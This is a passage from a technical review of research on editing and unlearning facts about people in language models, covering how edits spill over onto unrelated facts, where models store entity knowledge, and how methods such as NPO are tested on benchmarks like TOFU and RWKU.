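|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74 | 0.509 | −0.009 | −0.005 | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Citizenship | 91 | 0.004 | 0.172 | 0.081 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Field of work | 87 | 0.027 | −0.008 | 0.023 | 0.004 | −0.004 |

Sexism rose significantly after gender edits, and the other four flaws rose significantly after citizenship edits. Most of the gender edits changed a man to a woman, and most of the citizenship edits moved a European to Asia, the Middle East or Africa. After one edit, GPT-J wrote that the physicist Arthur Schawlow "is a female cat". After another edit made the French mathematician Michel Chasles stateless, the model described him as a legal concept that emerged after the Holocaust.

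The annotators knew which text came after the edit and what the edit had changed, so their expectations may have influenced the ratings. The rating guide also counts overemphasis on family life "when talking about women" as sexism. This criterion could hardly apply to a text about a man, so changing men to women would raise the sexism score even if the model were no more biased than before. In a much larger sample of 59,520 pairs, GPT-3.5 rated MEMIT's effect at 0.192 for xenophobia and 0.005 for sexism, though most of those edits probably did not concern gender.

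These examples have two sources that can't be told apart from the ratings alone. One is stereotypes the model learned from its training data, which an accurate edit could bring out by making the model treat someone as a woman or a foreigner. The other is damage to the model's representation of the person. Describing Schawlow as a cat after he was edited to be a woman looks more like the second, because no common stereotype explains it.

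### Damage without a visible link

Knowing that two facts are connected in the world does not help much in predicting such damage. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, edited GPT2-XL and tested it on 30,319 triples from a large knowledge graph. They measured spillover, which they call the "ripple effect", by the rise in perplexity. Perplexity goes up when a model gives the correct text a lower probability.

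Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 200 randomly chosen facts. Perplexity rose by 1.08 for facts one link away from an edited fact in the knowledge graph and by 4.05 for facts with no connection to an edited fact. The researchers then built a second graph, linking facts that the model represented in similar ways. In that graph, perplexity rose by 1.54 for the nearest facts and by 0.86 for the unconnected ones. Results were uneven across other editors and numbers of edits, but overall Wang and colleagues found no consistent relation between damage and distance in the original graph.

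They report that even the best existing editor severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. This appears to conflict with their own finding that only a few triples change significantly after a single edit. The figure also comes from only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues argue that damage to the edited person's other facts is a special case of the same effect, since a model represents facts about one person in similar ways. This fits the earlier finding that facts about the same subject have nearly identical keys. If Wang and colleagues are right, measuring how similarly the model represents different facts before an edit should show which ones are at risk.

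### GradSim

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed one such measure. For a fact x with question qₓ and answer aₓ, and a related fact y with question q_y and answer a_y, it is

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

The gradient ∇P lists, for every weight, how fast the probability of the answer changes as that weight increases. If two gradients point the same way, a small change to the weights that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. If they are at right angles, a small step along one gradient leaves the other answer's probability almost unchanged.

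Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested them on RippleEdits. They use "ripple effects" to mean the updates to related facts that an edit requires. The higher the gradient similarity (GradSim) between the edited fact and a related one, the more the edit usually raised the probability of the related fact's correct new answer. The highest correlation was 0.85. However, the points fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think are successful and unsuccessful edits. The gap between them can produce a high correlation even if GradSim is only weakly related to the change in probability within each cluster.

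They also examined three kinds of failure.

- *Negation.* After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" as well. Across many edits, the more likely the new answer became for the original sentence, the more likely it became for the negated one, in an almost linear relationship.
- *Over-ripple.* The models also answered "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. The gradient for this wrong answer was much closer to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
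- *Cross-lingual transfer.* An edit in English often did not change the answer in Chinese, or the reverse. GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to zero.

The failures across languages had very low GradSim, but the negated and original sentences had very high GradSim, although the abstract associates both kinds of failure with very low GradSim. The high similarity probably caused the negation failures. The phrase "is not a citizen of" shares nearly all its words with "is a citizen of", so an edit to one carries over to the other whether or not it should. GradSim therefore helps predict where an edit will spread, but it doesn't measure where the edit should spread.

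### CLaRE

The measure from Baser and colleagues, CLaRE, is simpler. It takes each fact's hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, about a third of the way through the layers, and computes

CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

This needs no gradients and stores only a few kilobytes per fact, so Baser and colleagues could compare all pairs among 11,427 facts.

They tested it on three models with five editors: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE. For each model, they chose 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one, and measured how far the unedited fact's answer shifted. They calculated this shift first as the absolute change in the log-probability of the original answer, and then as the overall change in the logits, the scores for every possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities. The table gives the range of Spearman rank correlations across the five editors.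 A correlation of 1 means the tested measure ranks the pairs in exactly the order of their shifts.

| Model | Shift in | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Log-probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT2-XL | Logits | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | Logits | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Log-probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
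| Llama 3 8B | Logits | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison, but the correlations may be too high. Baser and colleagues deliberately picked pairs with a wide range of shifts, whereas a random sample would contain far more pairs with almost no shift. For the same pairs, another of their tables gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3's logits, though these are still higher than GradSim's.

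Shifts were small when the CLaRE score between two facts was below about 0.7 and rose sharply above it. Most pairs score between 0.2 and 0.6, but some facts have many close neighbours. The most connected fact in GPT-J, Kate Winslet's British citizenship, scores above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. The next three are Audrey Hepburn's places of burial, birth and death, followed by Mark Wahlberg's citizenship. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 87.9% of the links join facts about different subjects. Facts about famous people may therefore be especially risky to edit, although they would have fewer neighbours in a corpus with fewer celebrities.

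A pair of facts can score high even when editing one barely affects the other. In GPT2-XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden score 0.88, but changing Denmark's capital to London moved the log-probability of Stockholm by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues also describe the effects for other high-scoring pairs as "minimal", but some of those effects are not small. One log-probability moved by 2.12, which is about an eightfold change in probability if they used natural logarithms.

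CLaRE's success is less surprising given how these editors work. All five write to the MLPs in the early or middle layers, using keys that the model computes from the hidden state at the subject's name. ROME's update changes another fact's value in proportion to the similarity of the two keys, and CLaRE measures the similarity of the hidden states that produce those keys. A high correlation is therefore good evidence about this family of editors, but it does not show that every possible change to one fact would disturb the other.

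### Why the two results seem to disagree

Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and changes in facts that should have stayed the same. Baser and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim on unedited facts, but the two studies measured different outcomes, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

Qin and colleagues measured changes in an answer's likelihood as positive or negative, rather than by size alone. For facts that the edit should update, they measured how much more likely the correct new answer became. Facts that should stay the same have no new answer, so the edit may make the old one more likely in some cases and less likely in others. These changes can cancel out, leaving no correlation even when many of them are large.

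Baser and colleagues ignored the direction of each change, so a rise and an equal fall count the same. An editor can use this measure to find which facts to check, but not to separate spillover from required updates. If an edit changes Maria's nationality from Austrian to Japanese, the probability of "Vienna" as the capital of her country should fall, but the measure would treat that fall like damage to the model's knowledge of her birthplace.

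### Overlapping storage

Neither measure explains why unrelated facts resemble each other inside a model. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this resemblance to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In a space with three dimensions, only three directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a network that represents six features in that space must let some of their directions overlap.

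They extended ROME's formula from one edit to a sequence of n edits. The value of an unrelated fact with key kⱼ then changes by

Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) · δᵢ

where kᵢ is the key of the i-th edit and δᵢ is the change it makes to its own value. The factor p is the same as s in the worked example above. If p is exactly 0 for every pair of keys, any number of edits leaves the other facts untouched. Otherwise the changes can build up. In that example, one edit moved the stranger's value by 0.2. After 100 such edits, the stranger's value would have moved by 20 if all the changes pointed the same way, or by about 2 if they pointed in random directions.

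Hu and colleagues computed p, a measure of overlap, for all pairs among 128 facts in eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most values were close to 0, but some were clearly larger in every layer of every model. Within each of three model families, larger models had less overlap. If this trend continues, the same edit should disturb fewer facts in a much larger model.

The paper's most striking example is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, whose keys in GPT-J's first layer have a p of 1.00. Hu and colleagues infer that editing one man's native language there would also change the other's. They suggest that such pairs overlap because their facts are closely related, but spelling is a more likely reason. Every pair of subjects with a p of 1.00 ends in the same letters, including "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel,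 so its first MLP processes the last token of a name before attention has added anything from the rest. Names with the same last token therefore get the same key. The two men's keys can differ in later layers, where editors such as MEMIT write, so the example is weaker than it looks.

Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason why long sequences of edits fail. Their derivation shows that overlapping keys are enough to cause interference when edits use ROME's formula, but not that this interference explains most of the observed damage. An editing method can also reduce the interference without changing how the model stores facts, as AlphaEdit does.

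### Distorted geometry

Spillover may occur because pairs of facts overlap, or because an edit distorts a structure that many entities share. Language models often arrange related things in a regular shape, such as the months of the year in a ring. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) propose that edits damage a model by breaking such shapes.

They trained a 2-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three independent circular orders. Its facts state which entity lies one to four places away in each direction. After training, the model recalled 94 to 99% of the facts, and its hidden states formed a ring. The researchers then used ROME to change an entity's neighbour and measured the distortion as

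R = ‖D\* − D‖ / ‖D‖

where D holds the distances between all pairs of entities before the edit and D\* holds them afterwards.

When the new answer was one place away from the old one, recall in an order that the edit should not have affected fell by about 2 percentage points. It fell by about 67 points at two places and about 75 at three or four. Distortion also increased with distance. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average, and across those edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

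Nishi and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3 8B with 36 false facts about months, such as "August comes eight months after January." As the false answers moved further from the true ones, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. The researchers see this as strong evidence of a causal link between the two but do not claim proof. A more distant answer may need a larger change to the weights, which could cause both the distortion and the lower score.

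It is unclear how much of this applies to people. The toy model is a tiny network, and changing one neighbour in it contradicts several other facts about the same order. Few facts depend on Maria's citizenship, so changing it need not disturb any arrangement of countries or people. Moving Vienna to Japan would be closer to what Nishi and colleagues tested. They have preliminary results for countries and their cities, but not for individuals.

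### How damage changes with distance

Most tests of spillover compare the edited or deleted facts with a general sample of everything else, so they reveal little about related facts that weren't targeted. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured damage at many distances from a target. It tested unlearning of dangerous biology rather than single edits to facts about people, but the same method could take a person as the target.

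They define the ripple effect as a curve, which in this report's terms mostly measures spillover:

R(x) = average of [U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′)] over all concepts c′ at distance x

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the changed model, and U is the share of multiple-choice questions about a concept that a model answers correctly. The researchers began with 584 biology topics, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write the questions from those articles. The distance between two concepts depends on how similar their articles are, as measured by a separate text model. The closest neighbours of the 2001 anthrax attacks include the weaponisation of anthrax and Bruce Ivins, the scientist the FBI blamed for the attacks.

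The benchmark has 352,961 questions. Rinberg and colleagues used it to test versions of Llama 3 8B from which eight methods had removed knowledge of dangerous biology. Accuracy fell most on questions close to the removed knowledge and, for nearly all methods, recovered with distance from it. The recovery was smooth with ELM, while TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same models on general knowledge had shown only minimal losses.

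The methods also reduced accuracy much more on the original test questions about dangerous biology than on new questions about the same topics. An unlearning method can therefore leave much of its target in place while damaging knowledge that should survive. Tests of deleting a whole person have to check for both failures.

Rinberg and colleagues found that damage fades with distance, while Wang and colleagues found no such pattern in a knowledge graph. The results are compatible because the two studies measured distance differently. Rinberg and colleagues used the similarity of texts, which is probably closer to similarity inside the model than the number of links in a graph is.

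Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B and found nearly identical curves for the same method. They conclude that the pattern depends mainly on the method, not the model. However, they compared models for only two of the eight methods. They tested ELM on all four models, a method called RMU on two, and the other six only on Llama 3. Their conclusion still fits the results for edits to people, where AlphaEdit disturbed other people's facts far less than LEGIBLE did on the same models. If shared storage alone determined the damage, changing the method should make much less difference.

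### Correlation and model size

None of these studies proves what causes spillover. Qin and colleagues and Baser and colleagues both state that their results are correlational. Facts with similar gradients or hidden states also tend to share words, topics and kinds of subject, any of which could contribute to spillover. A causal test would reduce the overlap between two facts, repeat the same edit, and check whether spillover fell by the predicted amount. The comparison of ROME with CPA comes closest, but it changed only the value written, not the overlap.

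There is also little evidence from large models. The models edited in these studies had at most 8 billion parameters, and the unlearning tests went up to 34 billion. Nishi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B represents months and days in rings, the kind of structure that an edit might distort, but they did not edit that model. Hu and colleagues found less overlap in larger models, which suggests that spillover onto strangers should decline with size. Testing this would require making the same edits to small and large models of one family, then asking each model about the edited person, similar people and strangers.

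## Where a model keeps what it knows about a person

How far an edit to one person's facts spreads depends partly on where the model stores facts. If a few weights held everything about Maria Keller and nothing else, an editor could change or delete her facts without changing anyone else's. Researchers have looked for this kind of separate storage at several scales, from single neurons to broad directions in the weights.

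### How a model recalls a fact

The account of recall outlined earlier comes mainly from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied about 1,200 facts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Once the model has recognised a name, early MLP layers add many of the person's attributes to the hidden state at the name, whichever one the prompt is about. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt, where later attention layers use it to extract the right attribute.

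To test the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state at the name into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. They measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, which rose through the layers to nearly half. For the pianist Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's top tokens included "piano", "composition" and "manuscript". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at the name cut the share in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

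They also stopped the end of the prompt from attending to the name in a block of middle or upper layers, which lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and did so in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt before the attribute does. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's queries, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the final answer first. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the state at the name, so attention does far more than copy the attribute ranked highest there.

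Some attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) also hold facts. In 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads held such links, and some held hundreds each. Translating internal states into vocabulary is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the results suggest that facts about a person are stored across many early MLPs and partly in attention heads that are also used for other people. An editing method that rewrites one MLP changes only part of what the model stores about a person.

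### Single neurons for single entities

Facts spread over many layers could still depend on a single entry point. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues searched for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that each respond to one person, place or thing. The name follows the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. A neuron here means one key in the MLP's first matrix and its value in the second.

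The search starts from prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama". For each neuron, the researchers took the activation a at the last token of the name and standardised it:

z = (a − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 general prompts. They then ranked all neurons by a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

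with both taken over the prompts about that entity. (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) A neuron with z-values of 8 and 9 on two prompts scores 144.5. One with values of 2 and 15 has the same mean but scores only 11.1, because it depends on what the prompt asks.

Yona and colleagues applied this to 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For 99% of them, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

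A stable neuron may not matter for recall, so the researchers tested what happened when they suppressed it. On their scale, 1 is normal recall and 0 is the model's recall for an unknown name. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut recall about Obama to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. But multiplying by −3 reverses the neuron's usual contribution and triples its strength, whereas multiplying by 0 would only silence it, so the result may exaggerate how much the model normally relies on the neuron.

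In the opposite test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name with "X", gave X the average hidden state of many entities, and activated one entity's neuron. They used the 109 questions for which the model ranked the right answer in its top five when given the real name. Activating the correct entity's neuron put the answer back in the top five for 63.3% of them. Activating another entity's neuron, or using the average state alone, did so for 1.8%. They chose the best activation strength for each entity from a range of 1 to 200, so the 63.3% is optimistic.

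The evidence about people is weaker than the totals suggest. Only 48 of the 200 entities are people, and 26 of their neurons passed the suppression test, compared with 56 of 82 for places. The 48 include Thor, Krishna and King Arthur, and bare first names such as David and Peter. The neurons for George Washington and Mark Twain failed the test. Everyone on the list is famous, so the results are weak evidence about someone like Maria.

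Some neurons also correspond to more than one entity. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search measures neurons at the end of the name. The last word is not the only factor, since Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, and most misspellings of Obama's name lead to the same one. Still, a neuron found for Maria Keller might respond to other Kellers.

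The results were much weaker in other model families. The table shows how many of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test. It also shows the number of entities, among those whose neurons passed, for which activating the top five neurons restored recall.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
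| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also reduced recall about the comparison entity. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B nearly matched the original, but it is a further-trained copy of the same model. It had the same top neuron for 190 entities, and 123 passes. Qwen3-8B gave weaker results. Even small groups of neurons explain only some behaviour. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), groups of up to 128 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B passed tests of necessity and sufficiency on 10.3% of new prompts.

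### Access and storage

Yona and colleagues suppressed the Obama neuron by changing its activation while the model ran. They didn't change any weights, so whatever information the weights held about Obama was still there. They describe these neurons as access points to facts stored elsewhere in the model. Permanently removing such a neuron might stop the model from producing facts about Obama, even though the later layers still stored his birthplace and his wife's name.

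Even unedited models often store facts that they cannot retrieve when asked. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies with fixed wording, and the models could recite the biographies but not answer questions about them. When the researchers instead mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person still had only one biography.

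In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap in much larger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually gives it when shown the article text before it. They count it as known only if the model usually answers all four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

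In the largest models, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled. A model that cannot answer questions about an obscure person may therefore still encode facts about her.

These results also complicate the evidence from the reversal curse, which seemed to show that models store a fact and its reverse separately. Calderon and colleagues attribute the curse to a problem with recall, because models that struggled to answer reversed questions did no worse on them than on direct questions when they could choose from a list. But a list also lets the model check each candidate in the direction it learned, so the result is consistent with a single stored fact that the model can retrieve in only one direction.

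### Whether location helps with editing

ROME's designers used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the strength of the tracing signal at that layer.

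Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to sit outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing those layers still worked.

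This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editors and other goals, including erasing a fact by making the right answer less likely. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

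They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This fits the finding by Holmov and colleagues that masking the edited weights often brings the old answer back. The experiment counts an edit as successful whenever the model gives the new answer or no longer gives the old one. An edit can achieve that almost anywhere in the model, so the experiment does not show that location is irrelevant to removing a fact.

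Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used a stricter standard in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. One of their tasks was to change which sports three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters associated with athletes. They confirmed that using causal tracing to choose which weights to change often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in the layers where an athlete's sport first becomes readable from the hidden state. These layers correspond to the enrichment step in Geva and colleagues' account.

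These edits held up better when the question became multiple-choice. Retraining the model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes also restored less of its knowledge about the other half. Guo and colleagues argue that tracing tends to pick out the parts that extract an answer, so the model can still reach the fact by other routes after an edit there. The two studies are therefore compatible. Where an edit is made matters little for changing an answer, but it seems to matter for changing the knowledge behind it. The athletes test is narrow, however, because it covers one attribute with only a few possible values.

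### Separate directions for recall and reasoning

Knowledge of people could be separate from general ability even if the two share neurons and layers. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in directions, which are patterns of change across a whole weight matrix. They sorted the directions by curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when the weights move that way.

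A memorised passage is very sensitive to a few directions, but different passages depend on different ones. Averaged over a large sample of text, those directions therefore look flat. Directions that many inputs use keep a high average. The researchers estimated the curvature of each matrix from two smaller ones:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

A records how the matrix's inputs vary together, G does the same for the error gradients at its output, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. An eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ and an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ together form a direction with curvature λμ. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept the most curved directions in two of the MLP matrices, up to 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

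| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

This is good evidence that reciting text and reasoning about it depend on partly different weights. The cut harms recall of facts less than recitation but more than reasoning, and it does not separate facts by subject. Accuracy on which person runs a company fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a band's lead singer or a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. A cut like this would probably remove facts about Maria before facts about Obama, along with rare facts about chemistry. It also damages arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned correctly up to the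 last step, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memorised text completely, since it tends to resurface after further training. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), which builds on their work, treats the loss of memorised examples as a different problem from unlearning, in which someone chooses what to remove.

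### Telling lost access from lost storage

When a model stops giving a fact, its answers alone cannot show whether the fact is gone. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models to forget well-known concepts. They then restored parts of the original models, five layers at a time, and scored the recovery from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Restoring the MLPs' value matrices, which are thought to hold the facts, gave a score below 0.001. Restoring the activations that select from those matrices gave a score of at least 0.8 when it covered the last few layers, and restoring attention as well raised the peak score above 0.9.

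Hong and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning changed how the models retrieve the knowledge without removing it. The high scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because activations from the last layers of the original model may already contain the answer. Copying them could therefore produce the answer even in a model that had lost the fact.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy in the other direction. They take hidden states from the model that should have forgotten a fact and insert them into the original model, at the point where it predicts the answer. If the original model can still produce the answer, those states carried the fact. For each layer, the score is

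erasure = (fall in log-probability with the unlearned model's states) / (fall with states from a model that never learned the fact)

limited to between 0 and 1, and a weighted average over layers gives the final figure. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the method gave 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00 to models that had never seen 10%, 50% and 100% of the facts.

This measure detects knowledge that remains in the model when it stops answering, but it could miss a failure of access in an early layer. If someone disabled the Obama neuron in layer 2, the facts might never reach the place Lee and colleagues examine. The score would then be close to 1, even though the later weights still held all the facts.

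Retraining is a better test of whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models on some of the facts they had been trained to forget, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining data did not contain those other facts, so the weights must have kept them.

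The same idea could settle what an entity cell does:

1. Train a model on varied biographies of invented people, including Maria, with every fact drawn independently, as in the data that Zucchet and colleagues used.
2. Find Maria's neuron, check that recall of her facts depends on it, and delete it from the weights.
3. Retrain the model on some of her facts, such as her birthplace and profession.
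4. Ask for the others, such as her birth date and university. Do the same with a second model that had the same retraining but never saw her biography.

If only the first model gives her birth date, the deletion blocked access to the date but left it in the weights. If neither model gives it, the fact may be gone, but that conclusion is less certain because another attack might still recover it.

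## Deleting everything a model knows about one person

To edit Maria Keller's citizenship, a researcher needs one old answer and one new one. A researcher who wants to delete everything about Maria has no new answer to write and no full list of the old ones. Texts about her may be scattered through the training data, and the model may hold facts that she would not think to mention. Researchers therefore usually count a deletion as successful if the changed model behaves like one trained from scratch on the same data without the texts about her. Training such a model for every request would cost far too much, so they try to approximate the result with a little further training of the existing model.

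By this standard, the model should still give "Austria" some probability, because a model that had never read about Maria would treat it as a plausible citizenship for someone with a German surname. A method that drives the probability to zero goes too far, and a probability of zero could reveal the deletion.

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) distinguishes entity-level unlearning, which removes everything about a person, from instance-level unlearning, which removes only chosen facts. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) provides a test for both, using 1,000 invented actors in five languages, with twenty facts about each actor. For example, a researcher can delete an actor's phone number and check that the facts about her career remain. Most other work on people concerns entity-level unlearning.

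### Three training objectives

Most methods start from a forget set of prompts x and answers y about the person. Below, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. It minimises

L_GA = average of log π_θ(y | x) over the forget set

A logarithm has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce this loss by making the answer even less likely. The updates to the weights also stay about as large after the model has lost the answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improves briefly, then general ability falls towards zero and the model writes gibberish. Stopping training early helps, but the right time to stop varies from case to case.

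Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their remedy. It minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

where π_ref is the original model and β is a positive constant. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight:

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start, the two models are identical and W is 1. With β = 1, W is about 0.02 once the answer's probability has fallen to 1% of its original value, so training almost stops lowering that probability. As β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent. A model trained with NPO tends to answer in fluent sentences that contain the wrong names.

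Refusal training gives the model a reply to learn instead. It minimises

L_refuse = average of −log π_θ("I don't know" | x)

This teaches the model how to respond to questions about Maria, and the formula doesn't include the true answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tend to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

Researchers usually add a retain loss, which is ordinary training on material the model should keep. Zhang and colleagues expected this to protect general ability and were surprised that, up to a point, it also improved forgetting. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes its content, which makes the response more like that of a model that had never read about the person.

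### Why invented people make an easier test

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made the comparison with a retrained model affordable by inventing 200 authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers fine-tuned a model on all 200 authors, tried to delete 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. For each question about a deleted author, they computed

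R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer, reworded)

with every probability adjusted for the answer's length. A statistical test then compares the values of R from the two models. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test cannot tell them apart, which is weaker than showing that they are the same.

None of the four methods in the original study passed this test, even when deleting only two authors. NPO with a retain loss later passed it for 20 authors while keeping most of the model's general ability, and it passed for 180 of the 200 when Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights.

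With invented authors, researchers know exactly which texts the model learned from about each person. But this design also makes separation easier than it would be for a real person. The model learns all the facts in one short fine-tuning run, after it has learned everything else. No film, city or other person in the training data is connected to the invented authors. The researchers also have the complete forget and retain sets, which no developer has for Maria.

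Deleting invented authors still damaged the model's knowledge of other people. When Maini and colleagues deleted ten of them from Llama 2 7B with gradient ascent and a retain loss, scores on the other invented authors fell sharply, scores on real authors fell less, and scores on world facts hardly changed. Plain gradient ascent can do far more damage. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025), using it to delete a single invented author, with 20 questions and answers, cut accuracy on general knowledge and real authors by 61 percentage points, to 22%. The invented author had no links to the real world, so shared knowledge cannot explain so large a drop. The method must have changed the model more than the deletion required, and Maini and colleagues' deletions of two authors left general ability almost unchanged.

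### Two hundred famous people

In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) moved the test to real people whom models already know from ordinary training. They took a public list of famous people and kept the 200 with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. The deletion method receives only a name, a short description and the model, with no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues therefore had the model write texts about each person to serve as the forget set.

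The benchmark has 13,131 forget probes, all based on facts that LLaMA3 8B could recall. They consist of 3,268 sentences with a gap to fill, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which use nine other ways to elicit a fact, such as offering a choice of answers or asking in another language. Another 11,379 probes test neighbour facts, which Jin and colleagues found by following the links on each person's Wikipedia page. After everything about Stephen King is deleted, the model should no longer be able to name the writer of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

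The table shows results for LLaMA3 8B, averaged over 100 people deleted one at a time. The last column is the score on TriviaQA, a general trivia test. The other columns measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply, from 0 to 100.

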